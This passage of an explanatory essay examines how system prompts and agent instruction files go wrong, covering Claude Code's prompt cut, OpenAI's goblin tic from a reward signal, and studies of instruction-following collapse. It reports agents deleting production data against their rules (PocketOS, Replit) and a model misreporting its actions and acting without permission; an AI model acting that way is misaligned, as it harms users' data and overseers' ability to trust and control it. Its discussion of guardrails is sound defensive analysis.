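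Stale text also turns up in the instruction files that software projects keep for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent's software adds these files to the prompt at the start of each session. Treude and Baltes ran an existing checker on 356 projects and found outdated references to code in 23.0% of them, according to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026). *Codified Context* (2026) reports at least two occasions when outdated instructions led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. The developers built a program that runs at the start of a session and warns the agent if the code has changed but the matching instructions have not.

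dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, searched for six common mistakes in the instruction files of 100 popular projects and found 207 instances. The most frequent, in 62% of files, was repeating style rules that another program already enforces. Their list also includes contradictory instructions, and files that an agent generated and nobody has revised since. Anthropic's documentation warns that when two rules contradict each other, "Claude may pick one arbitrarily".

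These checkers produce many false alarms. Patsakis and colleagues flagged 286 of their 407 prompts for containing language about being both concise and thorough. Many of those pairs may be compatible, such as an instruction to keep chat replies short and another to make reports complete. PromptLint, an off-the-shelf checker, also flagged four prompts for containing secret credentials, but none did. Someone who understands the product still has to decide which warnings matter, which is another reason to give each rule an owner.

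### Consistent prompts and disobedient models

A model may fail to follow a prompt even when the prompt has no contradictions and every rule has an owner. Llama-3.3 had a clear rule against answering off-topic questions, but it still answered most of the disguised ones.

Mason's later experiments show how poorly a prompt's text predicts a model's behaviour. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) ran the same 56 blocks of the Claude Code prompt on four models and scored how well they followed 22 of the instructions. One test checked whether the model kept TodoWrite out of commits, although general instructions elsewhere in the prompt said to use it. In English, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.00, the maximum, and Gemini Flash 2.0 scored 0.00. Gemini's score did not change when Mason rewrote the commit rule as a plain list of disabled and required items. The general instructions were still in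 the prompt, so Gemini may have been following those instead. Each test also had only three trials. But a text checker would give the same warning for both models, even though Haiku did not have the problem in the English test.

Tidying up a prompt can also make the model perform worse. When Mason removed a repeated TodoWrite instruction from the English prompt, Haiku's average score across the tests fell by 0.09. Repetition makes a prompt harder to maintain, but it may help the model follow the rule. A developer who merges duplicates should run an eval afterwards, even if the meaning of the prompt seems unchanged.

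Behaviour can also change when nobody has edited the prompt. Dingler cites a study of GPT-4 in which accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. A history of prompt edits alone would not include that change, so he wants it to record the model version too.

The software developer Ian Bicking raised a related objection to the official account of Grok's behaviour in July. Willison quotes him as arguing that a small prompt edit could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If he is right, the old instructions set off the behaviour, but xAI's training had left the model unusually easy to push into it. Better change control might have kept those instructions out of the prompt or removed them within minutes, but it would not have made the model less likely to follow them.

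## The case for fewer rules and more explanation

A system prompt can end up with too many rules even when every rule has an owner and every edit is reviewed. Although a code owner has to approve every change to the Claude Code system prompt, Anthropic's Claude Code team decided that it had too many rules and cut it by 80% for Anthropic's newest models. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar after the cut.

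Shihipar said the team had been "over-constraining Claude". He called an instruction not to do something "a very strong impulse for Claude", which becomes confusing when a user later asks for the opposite. The team now writes fewer instructions and gives the model more context.

He described such a conflict in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), published the same week. In transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the team found single requests that contained conflicting messages, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The conflicts arose between the system prompt, the user's request and skills, which are instruction files that the agent opens when a task calls for them. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder to do so.

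Checking the prompt for contradictions, as Mason did, would miss many of these conflicts. He could find the two contradictory TodoWrite rules because both were in the prompt. When a rule conflicts with something in a user's message, nobody can find the conflict in advance by reading the prompt. The developer can only make such conflicts rarer by forbidding less.

### What Anthropic took out

The old prompt instructed the model to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Shihipar explains that older models often wrote incorrect comments without this rule, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, for instance when complicated code needed a longer explanation. The new prompt replaces it with an instruction to write code that "reads like the surrounding code", including in how heavily it is commented.

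Anthropic may have dropped the ban on comments before. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, which compares the text visible in two versions of the program, lists an instruction not to add any comments among the lines Anthropic removed in September 2025. Shihipar quotes a differently worded ban from the prompt before the 80% cut, so the rule may have come back in between.

The team also removed examples. Earlier models needed many of them, but Shihipar found that the newer ones were more creative without them. This surprised Willison, because giving examples is one of his main tips for writing prompts. In September he found an illustration of Shihipar's point. The consumer prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The sample reply declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent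 Fable 5.1 the same request and got the same axolotl, in almost the same words. Some imitation was likely because the request was identical, but Claude could have chosen any animal.

Anthropic reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations" after the cut. This suggests that much of the old text was unnecessary for coding, but doesn't show that it was harmful. Claude Code also lost less than four fifths of its instructions, because the team moved guidance on code review and verification into skills and put instructions for using tools into the tools' descriptions. The team made several kinds of change, so the overall result can't show how much the prohibitions mattered.

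OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced costs by 33–67% in a sample of the company's internal tests of coding agents. OpenAI warns that results will vary by workload, and that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions that the user already expects. Repetition seemed to help Claude Haiku 4.5 in Mason's tests, so advice about repetition probably has to be specific to a model.

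Breunig suggests that newer models can do worse than older ones with clumsy instructions because they follow instructions more closely. He gives the example of Mike Taylor, who reviewed Fable and found that his existing skill for making presentations produced terrible slides. Taylor deleted a good part of the skill's instructions and got much better slides. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, which follows long instructions better than its predecessors but can stop work early because of an unclear or conflicting line in a skill.

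### A rule that is right nine times out of ten

Wu said that when the Claude Code team reviewed its old instructions, it found some that were right about 90% of the time and wrong the rest, by her rough estimate. One of these instructions required Claude to always verify changes to the front end, the part of a program that users see.

Suppose a user asks Claude for a quick fix to change a button from "Sign in" to "Log in", along with an updated test. Because the rule says "always", Claude has to start the application and look at the page, which may take longer than the edit. Claude must either break the rule or annoy a user who wanted something quick.

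The team rewrote the instruction to explain that testing the server behind a page usually can't show what the page is like to use, so Claude should run the application after "larger changes to the user experience". This lets Claude skip the check for the button. But Wu immediately doubted the new wording too, asking "What is a large change?" and suggesting that perhaps Claude should test small changes as well. She has a point, since the number of changed lines is a poor guide to the risk. One altered line of styling can hide a checkout button, and even a new label can be too long for its space.

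Because the model reads every instruction in every case, Wu advises developers to consider how a well-intentioned person could misread each one, and to soften it until it is always true. Shihipar's article suggests putting verification instructions in a skill, which keeps them out of unrelated work, although Claude still has to judge when to open it. OpenAI has the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, which tends to run broader tests than a small task needs. The company suggests telling the model to run tests "appropriate to the change", which leaves the same judgment to the model.

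The broadband company's rule "Never discuss prices" would fail Wu's test because it is wrong whenever a customer asks about a bill. The company could instead write, "Some discounts on our website have expired and we can't honour them, so check the current list before offering one." A model that understands the reason has no grounds for refusing to explain an invoice. The narrower rule suggested earlier, never to promise a discount that is missing from the list, would also solve the invoice problem, but the explanation is more useful in cases that neither version mentions, such as when a customer has found an old voucher and asks whether to sign up before it expires.

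### Giving the reason

Anthropic made a similar change to its rule on bullet points. The Fable 5 prompt of June 2026 discouraged them in most answers. According to Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of the page for that model, Claude's prose in reports and explanations was never to include bullets unless the person asked for a list or ranking. The prompt mentioned clarity and a natural tone, but it gave a clear reason only for avoiding bullets in refusals, where the extra care "helps soften the blow".

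Breunig calls Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers. He says they "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs. He blames this partly on a prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why. His explanation is plausible, because a model can obey a ban on bullets by removing only the bullet marks from a list.

The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of the page for the next model, is looser. It allows lists when they help with clarity, whereas before they had to be essential. It still tells Claude to avoid formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, but now explains that formatting makes a conversation feel more formal. With that explanation, a model can determine how to answer somebody who asks for packing advice in the middle of a conversation about a funeral.

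Breunig's claim about the cause is still a commentator's judgment. He didn't run Fable 5 with both versions of the rule and compare the writing. Better prose from Fable 5.1 would not show that the bullet rule had been at fault, because Fable 5.1 is a different model and its prompt has new instructions to keep answers brief and easy to scan.

Anthropic makes a more general argument for explaining rules in Claude's constitution, the document it uses in training to describe the values and behaviour it wants. An earlier version was a list of standalone principles. In the current one, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, comparing Claude to an experienced professional who doesn't need a rigid checklist, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. It also worries that a model could learn the wrong lesson from an unexplained rule. For example, a model trained always to recommend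 professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs.

The worry about training doesn't fully apply to system prompts, because a sentence in a prompt doesn't change the model's trained dispositions. The comparison with a professional still holds, though, because a new employee who knows why a rule exists can recognise a case the rule's author forgot, and a sufficiently capable model should be able to do the same.

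### An experiment with instruction files

The companies' evidence for shorter prompts comes from their own products. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which are closely related to system prompts. The test covered four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2.

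The agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established set based on real bugs in popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent tried every task without an instruction file, and again with one that a model had generated using the agent's recommended settings. On the new tasks, the agents also tried the developers' files. A task counted as solved if the finished code passed all its tests.

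| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated by a model | New tasks | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 | up to +19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. None of these changes in success is distinguishable from chance, so the study doesn't show that generated files make agents worse at solving tasks, though it does show that they cost more. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

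The agents followed the files. They used uv, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the project. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens with a generated file. The models obeyed instructions that took effort and didn't help them finish the job, which fits the Claude Code team's complaint.

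The study gives less support to the idea that shortness itself improves results. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect from the length of a file, and removing particular kinds of instruction from the generated files didn't change the outcome. But the developers' files averaged only 641 words, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a prompt of 20,000 words. Its measure of success also misses much of what such files are for, since an agent can pass every test while ignoring the project's naming conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping instructions about conventions that the agent couldn't learn from existing documentation. The extra cost may not be universal either, as *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study, of OpenAI's Codex agents, that reported gains in efficiency from AGENTS.md files.

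### Where longer and stricter rules survive

Anthropic has shortened the Claude Code prompt only for its newer models. Wu said that each model now has its own version and that older models still get the full text because they lack the judgment the short prompt relies on. A company that runs its support assistant on a small, cheap model therefore can't assume Anthropic's advice applies. It may also have to write and test a hotfix separately for each model it uses. Willison asked whether Fable or Opus could write more detailed prompts for the smaller Haiku, and Wu replied that the team had no hard data.

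Reusing one prompt everywhere also has risks. Branwen's *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts* describes a user who complained that Claude 4 models couldn't suggest even simple corrections to his blog posts. He had pasted an old ChatGPT system prompt into Claude, and it made Claude say almost nothing.

Anthropic's published consumer prompt for Fable 5.1 is about a quarter longer than the one for Fable 5, even though its rule on bullets is looser. Much of the new text is a section on song lyrics, which also covers drawings of protected characters and users who paste in a song line by line and claim to have written it. Anthropic's constitution recommends firm rules when mistakes have severe consequences, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would reward people for manipulating the model. The last condition applies to lyrics, because a rule that left room for exceptions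 would encourage users to argue for one.

In 2025, Anthropic softened a strict limit in Claude Code 2.0 of fewer than four lines per answer into a description of what is generally concise. But it expanded its prohibitions on dangerous uses of Git, the program that records a project's history, and banned forced changes to the main branch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly reserves words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for safety rules, required output and actions that should never happen. For decisions such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends giving the model criteria for choosing.

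Softer rules are also harder to test. A short program can check whether Claude has written a comment longer than one line, but a person has to judge whether its comments suit the surrounding code, and two reviewers may disagree. Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgment sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". After a hotfix, a company needs to know whether the fault has stopped. The broadband company can compare every discount its assistant promises with the current list, but if the instruction only asks the assistant to be careful with old offers, the company first has to decide what counts as careful.

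## The case for repairing the cause outside the prompt

The assistant will sometimes break the broadband company's rule about old discounts, however the company words it, because an instruction only changes how likely the model is to give a particular answer. A rule that holds in 999 out of 1,000 conversations still fails ten times a day at a company that handles 10,000 conversations daily. Critics of prompt fixes therefore want to know where a fault comes from and how much harm one failure could do. If training caused the fault, the developer should fix it in training. If a limit must always hold, such as a ban on deleting customers' data, ordinary code should enforce it whatever the model writes.

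### How the goblins got in

The instruction in Codex not to mention goblins or pigeons was a hotfix for a habit that came from training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the history. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially worried, because no eval had flagged a problem and a single goblin in a metaphor is harmless.

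The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities, Nerdy, had a system prompt that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

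Deleting the Nerdy prompt would not have solved the whole problem, because a third of the mentions came from conversations without it. OpenAI therefore looked at how it had trained the personality. One of the reward signals that scored the model's answers was meant to encourage the Nerdy style, but it also unintentionally favored creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same task without them.

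OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Even so, as mentions rose during training with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes later in training.
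4. OpenAI reuses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate finished text.
5. The model becomes more inclined to use the word, and the next round of examples contains more of it.

The fourth step matters most for later models, because a model can learn the word from such examples without being trained with the reward that first favoured it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The explanation fits the evidence well, although OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, which would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and measure how often it mentions goblins.

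### A repair that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees testing it in Codex noticed at once, and OpenAI added the instruction to the prompt as a stopgap. The instruction appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026).

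The stopgap covered one product. Arena, a site where people compare models, had no such instruction and posted a chart of creature words in its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reproduces the chart with Arena's remark that it gets to see GPT-5.5 "run free". On 5 May, about a week after OpenAI's explanation, the TidBITS writer reported that ChatGPT had started putting goblins into a long conversation about a presentation. It wrote, "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." He added his own stopgap, "And don't mention goblins!", to his personal instructions for ChatGPT.

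This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the habit was still in the model. It doesn't show that the Codex instruction failed, since OpenAI mentions adding it only to Codex. OpenAI's post came too early to include figures for any model trained entirely after the clean-up, so it can't show how well the repair worked.

Finding the cause also required access that few companies have. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an outside tester spent about an hour asking several GPT models short questions to get them to mention goblins. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten, with or without the Codex prompt. It also mentioned no goblins in 20 answers about fantasy and adventure. The tester took this as evidence against training as the cause. OpenAI, which could inspect the rewards and the training data, concluded that training was the cause.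 A company that rents a model can't inspect either. The broadband company could report a bad habit to its supplier, but it would have to tolerate the habit or write a hotfix until a new version arrived.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A language model can't delete a file or send an email by itself. It writes a request that other software carries out, so any company can add code between the model and the outside world to block requests. On 24 April 2026, a small company called PocketOS lost its live database when the software didn't block a request.

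Car rental firms use PocketOS to run their bookings. In Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live data. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. In an unrelated file it found an access token, a digital key that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, and used it to send Railway one deletion command. Within nine seconds, the command erased the live data and the backups that the company could see.

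The agent had been given written rules against this sort of thing. When asked to explain itself, it cited a blunt instruction never to guess and another never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. It then wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a confession is text generated from patterns, not evidence of understanding. The command is firmer evidence, and both Crane and Railway have published it.

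The rule about Git didn't literally apply, because the agent deleted the volume through Railway's own interface. That rule protected the project's history but not its database. The agent also guessed, despite the rule against guessing. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and that the real limits have to be in the systems an agent can reach.

Railway's account is in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so customers could undo them, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and recovered the PocketOS data. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, when he had only a three-month-old backup and had spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails.

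PocketOS wasn't the first company to lose data this way. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted records on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Checks, filters and missing tools

A delay before deletion works regardless of how the model reasons or what its prompt contains. A permission check acts earlier, by deciding whether a request may go ahead. The simplest version is a token with limited powers. Crane complained that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to a single project or environment, but that the setup screens didn't make this option obvious. If the token had been restricted to the staging environment, Railway should have rejected the command, however convinced the agent was that deletion would help.

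Other checks require a person's approval. In ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, for example, actions that need approval pause until the user reviews them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). The approval has to come through a channel the agent can't use. Crane suggests several methods, including a text message and typing the volume's name, but an agent that can find a token in an unrelated file could also type the name itself.

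A developer can also remove a dangerous tool, but this protects data only if the agent has no other route to it. Madden (2026) announces in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 of Prisma, a database tool, has no reset command, so an agent can't use one to wipe a database. Railway similarly offers agents a connection with a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for agents to go rogue is too strong, because the PocketOS agent could run commands and had found a working key, so it needed no special tool to delete volumes.

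If the risk is in what the model writes, a company can filter the output. Cloudflare sells a service that inspects each response and can block it before the user sees it. The broadband company could build a narrower filter that blocks any answer containing a discount code that isn't on the current list. The assistant could still write about an expired offer, but the customer wouldn't receive the code.

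Compaction can't delete a check like this, because the check isn't in the text the model reads. It also keeps working when the company switches to a new model.

### Retraining has regressions too

Retraining can remove a fault that a prompt can only suppress, but it takes longer and can damage other behaviour. The goblins, for example, came from training meant to improve a personality. Until a corrected model is ready, a prompt can reduce the fault, as Murray and colleagues found with Claude. OpenAI had few other options for Codex users in April besides withholding GPT-5.5.

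OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) compares the new version with the one from 7 October, using OpenAI's safety report. The new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures and scored lower on tests of health questions.

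| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Answers on HealthBench became about 12% shorter on average. Shorter answers have less room for useful detail, but the main score already adjusts for length, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The new version may still be better overall despite the lower score, since it makes fewer factual errors than the model OpenAI offered in August. Outsiders will find this hard to judge because OpenAI's announcement included no comparative results for flattery, the fault the company was trying to fix.

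A month earlier, OpenAI had cancelled a release because of regressions. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less lazy, but it wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A model that doesn't ask permission would be more likely to repeat what happened at PocketOS, which is a good reason not to rely on training to make a model ask first. In retraining's favour, OpenAI caught these regressions before release, and few companies test a one-line prompt edit as thoroughly.

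Even successful training leaves some failures. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5, or roughly one in 1,800, would be marked as potentially violating its harassment policy if the model's training were the only safeguard. OpenAI calls its estimation method experimental and expects a lower rate in real use, where other safeguards also operate. A developer can accept such a rate for insults if a filter catches most of them, but not for deleted databases.

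### What a filter can't recognise

Filters miss some bad outputs and block some good ones. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for related words, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter for "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed the raccoons, and one for every creature would have removed ordinary answers about frogs. Blocking "goblin" in ChatGPT's output would also interfere with requests for help with fantasy stories. The broadband company's filter would likewise miss an assistant's offer to "take ten pounds off" if it gave no code, and would block an assistant that correctly told a customer a particular code had expired.

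Better filters use a second model to judge the meaning of an answer, as many moderation systems do. They can distinguish an answer that says a code has expired from one that offers a code more often than a word list can, but they bring back some of the uncertainty that the company wanted to remove by using a programmed filter.

Code works best when a program can determine exactly whether something is allowed, such as whether a token grants access to a particular database. Tone is much harder to check. The goblin investigation began with a complaint that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI counted the words "goblin" and "gremlin" because they were easy to measure. A filter could bring both counts to zero and leave the chatbot just as overfamiliar.

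## How much each added rule costs the others

Programs are poor at checking things like tone, so companies mostly handle them by adding rules to those already in the system prompt. To measure how an added rule affects the others, a company needs two figures. The *follow rate* is the share of rules that a model obeys, averaged over its answers. The *all-rules rate* is the share of answers that obey every rule. A model can have a high follow rate and still break at least one rule in a third of its answers.

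Suppose the broadband company's prompt has 20 rules and the assistant obeys each one in 98% of its answers. If breaking one rule doesn't change the chance of breaking another, the assistant obeys all 20 in 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of its answers. If the company then adds five hotfixes that the assistant obeys equally well, it obeys all 25 rules in 0.98²⁵, or 60%, of its answers. The rate falls only because there are more rules to break. The assistant still obeys all of the original 20 in 67% of its answers.

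Now suppose the five hotfixes also lower the follow rate of every rule to 97%. The assistant then obeys all 25 rules in 0.97²⁵, or 47%, of its answers, and all of the original 20 in only 54%. This regression comes from *interference*, which means that a model obeys rules together less often than their separate follow rates predict. The company can detect the regression by scoring only the original 20 rules before and after the edit.

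Real failures may not be independent. If a model follows each of 20 rules in 98% of its answers, its all-rules rate could be anywhere from 60%, if no two failures occur in the same answer, to 98%, if they all occur in the same answers. The company therefore has to measure the all-rules rate directly.

In two studies from August 2026, compliance fell steeply as the number of rules grew, but their results differ on whether particular rules interfere with each other.

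### Up to twenty rules at once

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) wrote 24 short rules, such as using at most 50 words, including the word "therefore" or answering in JSON, a strict data format that programs can read. The main tests used the 22 rules that a simple program could check and left out two that needed a language model to judge. They drew 30 random sets of rules at each of seven sizes, from one rule to 20, and tried each set on ten requests for advice. The table shows how often the rules were followed.

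| Rules in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 62.1% | 53.5% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 60.4% | 43.3% | 20.0% |

The follow rate is an average, so if the rules had no effect on one another, it would have stayed at about 96% however many there were. The models also did much worse on maths and coding problems with 20 rules, though their ranking was different. On code, GPT-5-mini almost matched Sonnet (44.3% against 44.7%) and beat Gemini.

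But some of the fall comes from contradictory rules rather than disobedience. The 22 rules form 231 pairs, and Anand and Chattaraj list 15 that no answer could satisfy. One pair requires at most 50 words and at least 150. Nine of the others involve JSON, which has no place for things like a section heading or a separate summary line. Anand and Chattaraj left these pairs in because real prompts also contain contradictions. A set of 20 rules includes 190 of the 231 pairs, so on average about 12 of them (15 × 190/231) are impossible to satisfy.

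Many of the 12 impossible pairs share a rule, so a model doesn't have to break 12 rules to get around them. The list of pairs implies that it must break two to four, depending on the set, which limits the follow rate to about 82% on average. The pairs could therefore explain roughly half of Sonnet's fall and a quarter of GPT-5-mini's. Because of them, even a perfect model would have an all-rules rate of zero for every set of 20.

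A model's score also depends on which rule it breaks. A model that ignores the JSON rule loses one point, but obeying that rule in a set of 20 means breaking at least seven others. If another program has to read the answer, the developer would much prefer the JSON answer, despite its lower score.

Anand and Chattaraj show how this works with one answer from GPT-5-mini, which had eight rules to follow. The answer was valid JSON, kept to 29 words, mentioned a year and used "therefore". It left out the summary line, the short title and the heading for assumptions, and it wasn't all in lower case. They blame all four failures on the JSON rule, but their list of rules that can't be followed together pairs JSON with only the summary line and the heading. JSON allows lower-case text, and the model could have put a short title on the first line. It could therefore have followed six of the eight rules,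 instead of four, while still producing JSON.

### Pairs that a model could obey

To find avoidable conflicts, Anand and Chattaraj tested each pair of rules without the others. They predicted how often the model would follow both rules by multiplying the rates at which it followed each one alone. Sonnet did significantly worse than predicted on 26 of the 216 possible pairs, or 12.0%. Their interval for this share, 4.6% to 11.6%, doesn't include 12.0%, so the figure is best read as roughly one pair in ten.

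| Pair of rules | Predicted rate for both | Observed rate for both |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly five bullet points; a section listing assumptions | 100% | 0% |
| Three numbered citations; at least two named sources | 77% | 5% |
| At most 50 words; a heading for the reasoning | 100% | 40% |

Sonnet always followed the bullet-point rule and the assumptions rule when given each alone, but never followed both when given them together. The assumptions section must list at least two items. Sonnet may have added these as bullets on top of the five it already had, instead of counting them towards the five.

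Anand and Chattaraj conclude that conflicts of this kind drive the collapse, but their counts don't fit that explanation well. GPT-5-mini had the fewest avoidable conflicts, 23 compared with Sonnet's 26 and Gemini's 34, yet its follow rate fell the most. They acknowledge that the total number of rules mattered more for GPT-5-mini than the number of conflicting pairs.

Rules can also help each other. In all three models, the pairs of rules that did significantly better than predicted outnumbered those that showed an avoidable conflict (42 to 26 for Sonnet). The rule about named sources often benefited, and Anand and Chattaraj suggest this is because a required section gives the model somewhere to put the sources.

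Models only partly shared the same pattern of conflicts and benefits. The correlation between one model's pattern and another's was between 0.23 and 0.28, where 1 would mean the same ordering of pairs and 0 no relationship. A company that switches models can't assume its old list of troublesome pairs still applies.

### A collapse without clashing pairs

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with 36 kinds of rule, using between one and 12 at a time. A typical task was to write a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with certain words included and a limit on word length. Programs made all 369,753 checks. Unlike Anand and Chattaraj, Vasileva removed impossible combinations before testing, rejecting about 98% of the candidate sets of 12.

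The models still did much worse with more rules. For *k* rules, the average follow rate was close to 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹, so each added rule cut it to 92.2% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted this formula to sets of one to eight rules, and it predicted the results for nine to 12 rules to within 0.2 points. With eight rules, the average follow rate was 41% and the all-rules rate was 5.7%. The all-rules rate first dropped below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5, six for Claude Opus 4.7, four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three or fewer for the other 12 models.

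Vasileva then looked for pairs of rules that models tended to break in the same answer. Her measure runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no relationship and a negative value means models tend to follow one rule at the expense of the other. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067, more than half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero, and only one was negative. The strongest relationships were between rules that depend on the same feature of the answer. For instance, one rule set the number of sentences and another required their first letters to spell a word, so a model that wrote the wrong number of sentences broke both. She concludes that no way of choosing or arranging rules avoids the collapse, and that only a model that follows each rule more reliably will do better.

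Vasileva's averages also include failures that have little to do with following several rules at once. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on possible tasks were refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when she let it write up to 16,384 tokens, four times as many as before. The averages also combine very different models. Raising 41% to the eighth power predicts an all-rules rate below 0.1%, but the actual rate was 5.7%, probably because GPT-5.5 and a few others succeeded far more often than the rest.

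### Alone or in a crowd

The two studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Anand and Chattaraj compare the model's performance on a pair of rules with its performance on each rule alone. Vasileva compares rules within sets of the same size, where the other rules have already lowered each rule's follow rate.

Her measure would miss the harm in the example of the five hotfixes. If every rule drops from 98% to 97% and the failures remain independent, the relationship between any two rules is zero, even though the hotfixes have made the assistant worse. In her results, this harm appears in the factor of 0.922. It is also interference, but spread across all the rules rather than concentrated in a few pairs.

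Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) had already used both baselines on the same data in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave ten models up to ten compatible rules for a piece of writing, or up to six style rules for a short program. For six of the models, they then tried to predict how often the model would follow all the rules at once. With ten writing rules, multiplying the follow rates for each rule alone gave predictions that were off by 34 points on average. Using follow rates measured with the other nine rules present reduced the error to 2 points.

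Failures among ten compatible rules were therefore close to independent, as Vasileva found, but the rules were followed much less often than when each was given alone. A developer who tests a hotfix in an otherwise empty prompt will overestimate how often the model follows it. Using a language model to grade the answers can add to the error. With ten rules, GPT-4o judged that 65.7% of answers followed all of them, while a program that checked each rule found that 21.3% did.

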